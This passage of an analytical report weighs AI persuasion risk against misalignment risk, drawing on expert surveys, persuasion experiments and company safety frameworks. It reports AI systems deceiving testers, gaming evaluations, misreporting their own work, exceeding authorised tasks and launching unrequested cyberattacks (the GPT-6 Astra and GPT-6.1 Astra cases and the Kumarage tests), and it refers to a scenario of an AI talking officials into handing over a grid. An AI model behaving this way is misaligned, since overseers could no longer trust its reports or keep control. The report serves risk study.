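| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
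| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

The intervals allow for chance in which experts happened to take part. They don't allow for the possibility that experts in general are wrong.

Ranking risks by average severity can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. Averaging treats each step on the scale as equally large, although "substantial" covers up to 99 deaths and "catastrophic" starts at a million. For example, if risk A is certain to do substantial harm, it scores 3. If risk B has a 40 per cent chance of being catastrophic and is otherwise negligible, it scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. B ranks as less severe, though most people would fear it far more.

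### Misalignment against persuasion

This may be why AI misalignment is not among the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered its chance of causing a catastrophe by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, so under business as usual it was about 17 per cent. That is higher than the figure for false information and slightly higher than that for competition.

No single entry corresponds to persuasion. The closest are false information, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", and the loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without shared facts. Of the three, only false information is in the top five, but it is the furthest from what most people mean by persuasion, because its definition covers AI systems that spread errors inadvertently. It would include a chatbot that tells many patients to take the wrong dose, whereas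 a government's propaganda campaign belongs under disinformation.

Under business as usual, misalignment is about 1.3 times as likely as false information to cause a catastrophe (17 against 12.8 per cent). With mitigations, misalignment is at 9 per cent and each of the three information risks is between 5 and 10 per cent, so misalignment is between 0.9 and 1.8 times as likely as any one of them. These ratios are all far below Barnes's factor of ten and the sceptic's factor of a hundred.

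However, Barnes and the sceptic were estimating existential catastrophe, while the experts were estimating harms that might be a tiny fraction of that size. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five catastrophes from misalignment would become existential, but only one in fifty from false information. The existential risks would then be 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 per cent and 12.8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.26 per cent, a ratio of about 13. So the experts' answers are compatible with Barnes's ratio and many others.

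"Dangerous capabilities" has the highest chance of catastrophe in the table, at 21.5 per cent, and it complicates the comparison further because it covers deception, persuasion and harm from misaligned systems. Some of that figure must therefore concern persuasion and some misalignment, and part may concern both, as in the grid story. Adding the whole figure to either side would put that side well ahead.

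### Why eighteen risks of 10 per cent don't make 180

Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

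The study is inconsistent about whether its 24 risk categories overlap. According to its supplement, they were designed to be mutually exclusive because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But according to a footnote in the main text, the repository's coders never treated them as mutually exclusive. The footnote is the better guide to the results, because although a coder has to choose one category for a bioweapon scenario, experts on weapons and experts on dangerous capabilities could both count the same pandemic.

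In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into a total, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The arithmetic supports them. Eighteen risks of exactly 10 per cent add up to

18 × 10% = 180%

which can't be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

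And if all eighteen catastrophes happened in the same futures, the chance would be just 10 per cent.

Independence is hard to believe here. Suppose that in one future out of five, society handles AI badly, and each of the eighteen risks then has an even chance of causing a catastrophe. In the other four, none of them does. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 20 per cent, not 85. The experts weren't asked for the chance of at least one, so the survey can't distinguish between these cases. (Anyone who accepts the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities must put the total at least that high, since one category can't exceed the whole.)

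Some categories, such as competition, are risk factors that cause harm only through other categories. A company racing its competitors might release a system that helps someone build a weapon, and the resulting deaths could count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts were not told how to count such cases, so their answers could be involvement counts, removal counts or a mixture.

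### Different catastrophes, different experts

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, any of which could justify the top rating. Besides deaths and financial losses, its examples of catastrophe include civil wars, an "inability to discern facts", authoritarian lock-in and a global loss of privacy. When rating false information, one expert might picture a bad investment boom that costs $100 billion and another might picture a war, but both would record their answers in the same category.

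Saeri and colleagues count a general inability to tell truth from falsehood as a catastrophe in its own right, which affects how persuasion compares with alignment failure. That inability is very close to what "loss of consensus reality" means, so this category can reach the threshold without anyone dying. A misaligned system would usually have to do something further with its power to reach it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

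The money threshold also shows how much small choices matter. It was originally $10 billion, but people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. This is reasonable, since a specialist in fraud may have no informed opinion on rogue AI, but it means that different groups rated different risks. There were 125 experts in misalignment, 96 in disinformation and influence, and only 34 in environmental harm. People often choose a field because they think its dangers are serious. If this is truer of people who study misalignment than of people who study chatbot errors, the gap between 17 and 12.8 per cent may partly reflect the experts' choice of field. The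 gap is uncertain anyway, because the interval for false information extends to 18.1 per cent.

The figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. The written comments on misalignment suggest that opinions differed widely. Some experts called it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought that current systems have no goals of their own and that the risk is implausible. The average could therefore be 17 per cent even if hardly any expert gave a figure close to that. All of these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have changed some experts' views on what agents will do against instructions.

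### What worries the same experts most

Saeri and colleagues also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked them to pick up to three that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

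Misalignment was not among these five, so at most 21.6 per cent of the experts chose it. Two forms of persuasion-driven harm therefore ranked at least as high as misalignment for concern, although the experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. The two rankings also differ on overreliance on AI, which was eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

Dividing persuasion into several categories probably hid some of the concern about it. If the list had combined disinformation with the loss of consensus reality, 22.1 per cent of the experts would have picked the combined category if the two groups overlapped as much as the totals allow, and 43.7 per cent if nobody chose both. The higher figure would have put the combined category first, far ahead of weapons.

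### How the list changes the answers

Psychologists have found that dividing a list differently can change people's estimates as well as the way the votes are counted. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that different descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. In their theory, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

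support for A / (support for A + support for B)

If A can be split into A₁ and A₂, the support for A is usually less than the support for A₁ plus the support for A₂. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes them more vivid.

In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen person who had died in the United States had died of natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. Both groups were judging the same set of deaths, so naming two diseases had raised the total by 15 percentage points.

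An older experiment used a fault tree, the kind of diagram Barrett and Baum later drew for superintelligence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each one caused the failure. With the full list, people assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several branches that had accounted for about 39 per cent of failures. The "other" category should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose to only 14 per cent because people largely forgot about the causes that were no longer listed.

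By this reasoning, respondents will rate manipulation as less dangerous when a survey lists it as one item than when it lists propaganda, fraud, false information and emotional dependence separately. The Delphi study lists misalignment as a single item, but the item's definition names several things a misaligned system might do, which could have a similar effect to listing them separately.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a related bias that they call partition dependence. When people spread probability over a set of options, they seem to start by giving every option the same share and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias with separate events and with ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

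The Delphi experts also had to spread probability over the five levels of severity. An even split would give each level 20 per cent, so a tendency towards an even split would raise any estimate of catastrophe below 20 per cent.

It is easy to calculate how much this could matter. Suppose an expert's answer is 40 per cent equal division and 60 per cent real belief, and the expert believes that a risk has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The answer would be

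0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

If the survey had merged its three lowest levels into one, the equal share would have been a third instead of a fifth, and the same expert would have answered 14.5 per cent. If the expert believes another risk has a 20 per cent chance, the answer for that risk would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 20% = 20%, so a tenfold difference in belief shrinks to about a 2.2-fold difference in the answers.

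The 40 per cent figure is invented, and the real one could be much smaller, because these experts rated subjects they knew and had three rounds to reconsider. But a bias of this kind would make the 24 risks look more alike than the experts believe they are. It would also partly explain why so many risks ended up between 5 and 20 per cent. The small gap between misalignment and the information risks is therefore weak evidence that the true gap is small.

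### A part that came out larger than the whole

A series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, contains something like a natural test of wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of them asking AI researchers about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)* reports the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents. Each of them who reached the questions on extinction got one of three versions:

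- the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity
- the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it
- the probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years

The median answer was 5 per cent to the general question and 10 per cent to the question about control. Yet anyone killed because humans could not control an advanced AI system has presumably been killed by an AI advance, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The same difference appeared in the 2022 edition.

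Support theory predicts that people's probability estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Here the estimate for a single part exceeds the estimate for the whole, which is a more extreme mistake. Similarly, in an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than a thousand people than to a flood anywhere in North America that drowned as many. A named cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. "Inability to control" describes part of how a catastrophe would happen, while "future AI advances" gives no such detail.

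The medians of 5 and 10 per cent probably make the answers look further apart than they were. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest number of people change their answers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The 51 per cent must be for the question about control, because a median of 10 requires at least half of the answers to be 10 or more. The highest and lowest shares differ by about one respondent in eight, which was enough to double the median. Different people answered each version, so some of the difference could also be chance.

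Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a report by a Hungarian news outlet, describes the newest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median for the general question had risen to 10 per cent, the same as for the control question a year earlier. The average was 18.3 per cent for the general question and 18.2 for all three versions together. The two more specific versions together must therefore have averaged slightly less than the general one, so the control question could have had a higher average than the general one only if the hundred-year question had a lower one. Portfolio gives no median for the control question alone, so its figures neither confirm nor overturn the 2023 result.

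Answers to other questions in the same survey also depend heavily on wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year for automating every occupation. It is hard to see what work would be left for people in the 56 years between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also finds that expert surveys give substantially different results when the framing changes.

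Who answers can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly changed version of the general question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' 5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. The AI Impacts survey has a milder selection problem. For its latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the names.

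### Concern about persuasion, estimates of extinction

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and those involving persuasion ranked highest. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69 and 72 per cent said so about several other dangers, including engineered viruses in the hands of dangerous groups. The figure for a powerful AI system with badly set goals was 46 per cent.

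These numbers don't show that persuasion is the larger risk, because they measure concern rather than probability and the question didn't set a threshold of harm. A researcher who is certain that deepfakes will damage elections, and who thinks a misaligned AI is unlikely ever to kill anyone, could consistently express more concern about deepfakes and still believe that most of the risk of extinction comes from misalignment. The Delphi experts' choices show a weaker version of the same pattern.

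Another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance might still name something else, because the question asks for one answer and most people have more immediate problems. An open question also gives respondents no list to remind them of extinction.

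### Two earlier surveys

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about scenarios for existential catastrophe. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* described five: a superintelligent system takes over, many AI systems seek influence and eventually slip out of control, systems pursue easily measured goals at the expense of what people care about, AI makes a war worse, and people misuse AI. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe from AI had happened and estimated how likely each scenario was to have caused it.

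The respondents disagreed widely, had little confidence in their own answers, and gave considerable probability to scenarios that were not on the list. Persuasion was not on the list, so a respondent who feared a dictatorship built on AI propaganda could have put it under misuse or under "other", and one who feared a manipulative AI would have had to choose between several of the scenarios. The experiment with the car that wouldn't start suggests that respondents may also have given "other" too little probability. The survey is a useful record of how divided specialists were five years ago, but it can't be used to estimate how the risk from persuasion compares with the risk from alignment failure.

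In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants forecast threats to humanity and then tried to change each other's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century, which was the median among the AI experts. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was about 0.4 per cent. Months of argument, with rewards for good reasoning, did little to close the gap.

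The tournament's threshold for catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues say this difference is why forecasts from such tournaments were so much lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5 per cent, is more than sixty times the top of that range. The threshold must explain much of the gap, but the choice of participants might too. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

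Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting an event that anyone could later check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This is close to the outcome Barnes feared, and forecasters don't have to assign it to a category. But democracies can fail for many reasons, and the 25 per cent includes all of them. To isolate the effect of persuasion, researchers would have to ask the same experts for a second estimate, assuming equally rapid progress but AI no better than a human at changing minds. If they said 20 per cent, persuasion would have a removal count of 5 percentage points.

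## Experiments on AI persuasion and deception

In text conversations between strangers, current AI systems change opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Researchers found this in controlled experiments that randomly assign participants to talk to an AI, to a human or about something neutral. Other experiments place an AI system in an invented situation and record whether it misleads anyone.

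The persuasion experiments measure a capability, because researchers tell the system to persuade, while the deception tests mostly measure a tendency, because nobody tells it to deceive. Shifts in opinion and rates of misbehaviour have no common unit, so the results can't be ranked against each other directly, but they are still useful for judging single steps in the scenarios.

### What changes people's political opinions

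Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, describe three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The models had instructions to win people over to a set position on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position in the average set-up. (This is a distance on the scale, so it doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides.)

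A conversation with an AI model moved people's views 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word written argument did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added only about 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Of eight rhetorical strategies, concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

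### Against debating champions and professional canvassers

None of this shows whether a skilled human could do as well. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with several groups of people in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy questions, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

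| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
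| AI | 6 models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

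The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This explanation also suggests where the advantage might be smaller. The platform blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared text, as a lobbyist or campaign team would. They were also strangers to the participants. An official's trusted adviser might be more persuasive than a debating champion in a 14-minute typed conversation.

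Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to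 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

### Does training for persuasion make a model less truthful?

In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that one method of making chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised accuracy by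 4.9 percentage points but hardly changed persuasion.

A company's own training can have a larger effect. The researchers compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. (An AI model with web access checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.)

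The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An AI that lied much more, or chose its lies better, might get a different result.

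These findings are a reason to count persuasion and deception separately. Across all the 2025 conversations, 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate, so an AI can change opinions on a large scale while mostly telling the truth. A false claim is also not always deception, since a model that gets one statistic wrong while producing 25 others may simply have made a mistake.

Involvement and removal counts would also differ greatly here. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and roughly 30 per cent of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. Nearly every such conversation would therefore involve some falsehood. But removing every inaccurate claim would still leave more than 15 accurate ones, almost three times the total number of claims in the average set-up. If the number of claims persuades people, most of the effect would remain.

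In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This difficulty in noticing inaccuracy would help a persuader who lies deliberately as much as one who is careless with facts.

### One test, several risks

Deception tests need a different design, because a system that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, gave eleven models 1,052 invented situations, mostly set in workplaces. An AI model wrote the situations and a checklist of warning signs for each, and another AI model marked the answers. A test counted as positive if the answer met more than 30 per cent of the checklist, with the clearest signs given the most weight. The rate of positive tests ranged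 from 14 to 73 per cent across the models.

The framework has seven categories of risk:

- reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted)
- deception
- evaluation gaming
- subverting controls
- sabotaging research
- influence operations
- manipulating successor systems

"Influence operations" here means that a model shapes what decision-makers hear to serve its own objectives, not organised propaganda, which is the usual meaning. The pitch to the minister and the regulator in the grid story would be an example. For most of the models, this category had the highest rate or tied for the highest.

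The seven categories overlap in their definitions, situations and scoring. A model that hides its abilities from testers fits the definitions of both deception and evaluation gaming. The framework has six types of situation, such as games with hidden information and long-term planning, and uses each type to test between three and six of the categories. In one situation, an AI coordinating a product launch needs three managers to approve it despite a known fault. Kumarage and colleagues classify this situation under influence operations, but its scoring checklist also includes signs of deception, omission and concealment, so a model that misleads the managers gets a worse score for influence.

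The results reflect this overlap. Of the eleven models, four had rates above 60 per cent for deception and four had rates above 60 per cent for influence operations. Three models were in both groups, whereas one or two would be expected if the two tendencies were independent. Across all eleven models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this correlation may come from using the same AI models to write and mark all the tests. Either way, a high score for influence operations isn't a second, independent warning about a model that already scores high for deception.

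Low scores are hard to interpret. GLM-4.7 tested positive in 71 per cent of situations, and its successor, GLM-5, in only 14 per cent. Kumarage and colleagues can't tell whether the newer model is much safer or better at recognising a test. They note that situations designed to check whether a model would notice it was being tested produced the lowest average positive rate of any type, 29 per cent. In the grid story, the developers saw this kind of improvement and drew the wrong conclusion. Persuasion experiments are less prone to this error because they measure a change in the human participants.

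A single simulation can also produce evidence about several risks. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026), an article in the partisan American outlet The Blaze, describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a simulated environment. The institute recorded fake identities, attempts to influence a reviewer, and cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. One run could therefore add to the totals for cyberattack, deception and persuasion. According to the article, GPT-6 Astra influenced the reviewer more than six times as often as an earlier model did, and created a fake identity almost three times as often. Without the underlying rates, these ratios don't show how common the behaviour was. The model still occasionally carried out a full attack after the researchers had told it to stay within named parts of the environment, which makes it less likely that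 an unclear instruction explains the attacks.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results of this kind have already stopped a product launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of that model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

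It is hard to say how much of this was deception in the strict sense. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. An AI that gives a false account of its work is deceptive if it does so to hide something, but not if it kept poor track of what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. News reports of the decision also give no rates and leave open whether either fault alone would have stopped the launch, so deception played a part in the decision but may not have been necessary for it.

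The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. That trade-off matters for forecasts of alignment failure because customers pay for persistence. OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company also plans to use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This training may work, but it could also repeat the mistake in the grid story, where the system learned only to pass the tests.

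### Did persuasive AI arrive first?

In 2021, Barnes thought highly persuasive systems might become possible at least a year before AI that plans strategically over months. The experiments partly support this. AI systems were already out-persuading champion debaters in tests that began in October 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face nine months later could coordinate a complicated operation over several days, which is far short of planning for months across many fields.

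But Barnes was describing systems that win people's lasting trust or affection, which is a much stronger effect than a 13-point shift in opinion. Both sets of experiments used short conversations about a chosen issue, and neither tested whether people would come to rely on the AI for their view of the world. They therefore can't show that any of the three systems in the forecast exists.

The results are closer to a scenario from one of Barnes's readers, in which ordinary AI makes propaganda twice as effective. Among follow-up participants, the AI's immediate effect was 1.8 times the human persuaders' (12.9 points against 7.3).

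The 2025 experiments also tested part of Barnes's reasoning, that persuasion would improve quickly because feedback on short conversations is cheap. Training on such feedback did help, but less for the most advanced models, which gained only about 0.6 points on average. However, the experiments used about 56,000 conversations, while Barnes imagined a budget that would pay for 30 million, so the results don't show what about 500 times as much feedback would do.

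### From a test result to a catastrophe

Suppose a propaganda campaign persuades one adult in 50 to have a single conversation like those in the 2026 experiments. If the effect were the same as in the experiments, average opinion in the country would shift by 12.9 / 50, or about 0.26 points. Ten months later, the remaining shift would be 1.9 / 50, or about 0.04 points. That could matter in a very close vote, but it is far from establishing a permanent dictatorship. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody knows yet whether the effects add up. A rival campaign with the same technology might also cancel the effect out.

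Hackenburg and colleagues list several obstacles to mass persuasion, including the difficulty of getting unpaid people to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation. They also write that power could become concentrated even if no side has better technology. If all sides rely on the same few AI systems, the companies that build them can decide which positions the systems will argue for.

In the grid story, the system only has to convince a few officials who already work with it, so reaching a large audience is not an obstacle. But handing over a power grid is a far bigger decision than giving away part of a £1 bonus, and the officials have months to think and colleagues to consult. Anyone using the experiment to support this scenario would have to argue that the AI's advantage holds despite these differences.

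Deception tests leave a similar gap. For a single kind of situation, the chance of a catastrophe is a product of four factors:

chance that the situation arises × chance that the system deceives in it × chance that the deception works × chance that a catastrophe follows

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 50, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. At best, a test measures the second factor, and only for situations that the testers designed to tempt the system. Even a perfect measurement of it would leave the other three factors as uncertain as before.

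A low rate of deception in tests is not necessarily reassuring, because a widely used system has many opportunities to deceive. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deceiving someone in each suitable situation, and 5,000 such situations arise independently, the chance that it deceives someone at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Whether that matters depends on how often people would catch the deception and how much damage a single success could do.

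Evidence that AI is persuasive raises the estimated risk from alignment failure as well as from persuasion alone, because misaligned systems can also use persuasion. To use Barnes's proportions, suppose persuasion without alignment failure has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and alignment failure has a 10 per cent chance, including 2.5 per cent from cases that also need persuasion. If someone concluded from the experiments that every catastrophe that needs persuasion was twice as likely, the first figure would rise to 2 per cent and the second to 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 per cent. The ratio between them would fall from 10 to about 6, but the risk from alignment failure would rise by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for persuasion alone.

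## The risk categories companies and regulators use

A company about to release an AI model has to decide which dangers to test for, even though no experiment can yet show how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. Each danger on the list usually gets its own tests, and perhaps a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. A danger that is missing from the list, or that falls between two categories, may get neither.

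OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise these rules, but it was still applying them in September 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1.

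The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to comply with part of the AI Act. Its drafters call it a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) deals with catastrophes and applies only to the most advanced models.

| Document | Date | Main categories | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself | Left to other policies |
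| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A category without levels |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | A category with one "exploratory" level |
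| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | A category that developers must always assess |

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An earlier beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked four risks, including persuasion. At that time, the company said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A high score for persuasion alone could therefore have stopped a launch.

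The April 2025 version removed persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
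- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit its criteria but did not specify which ones it fails. The last one is a likely candidate, since a propaganda campaign takes time and people can respond to it. But if persuasion has a point of no return, as Barnes thinks, the harm would count as irremediable. Persuasion may also fail the measurability criterion. Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion, but nobody knows how large a shift in opinion it would take to establish a dictatorship.

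OpenAI's other reason was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of its origin. In the meantime, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to the Model Spec (a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave), limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

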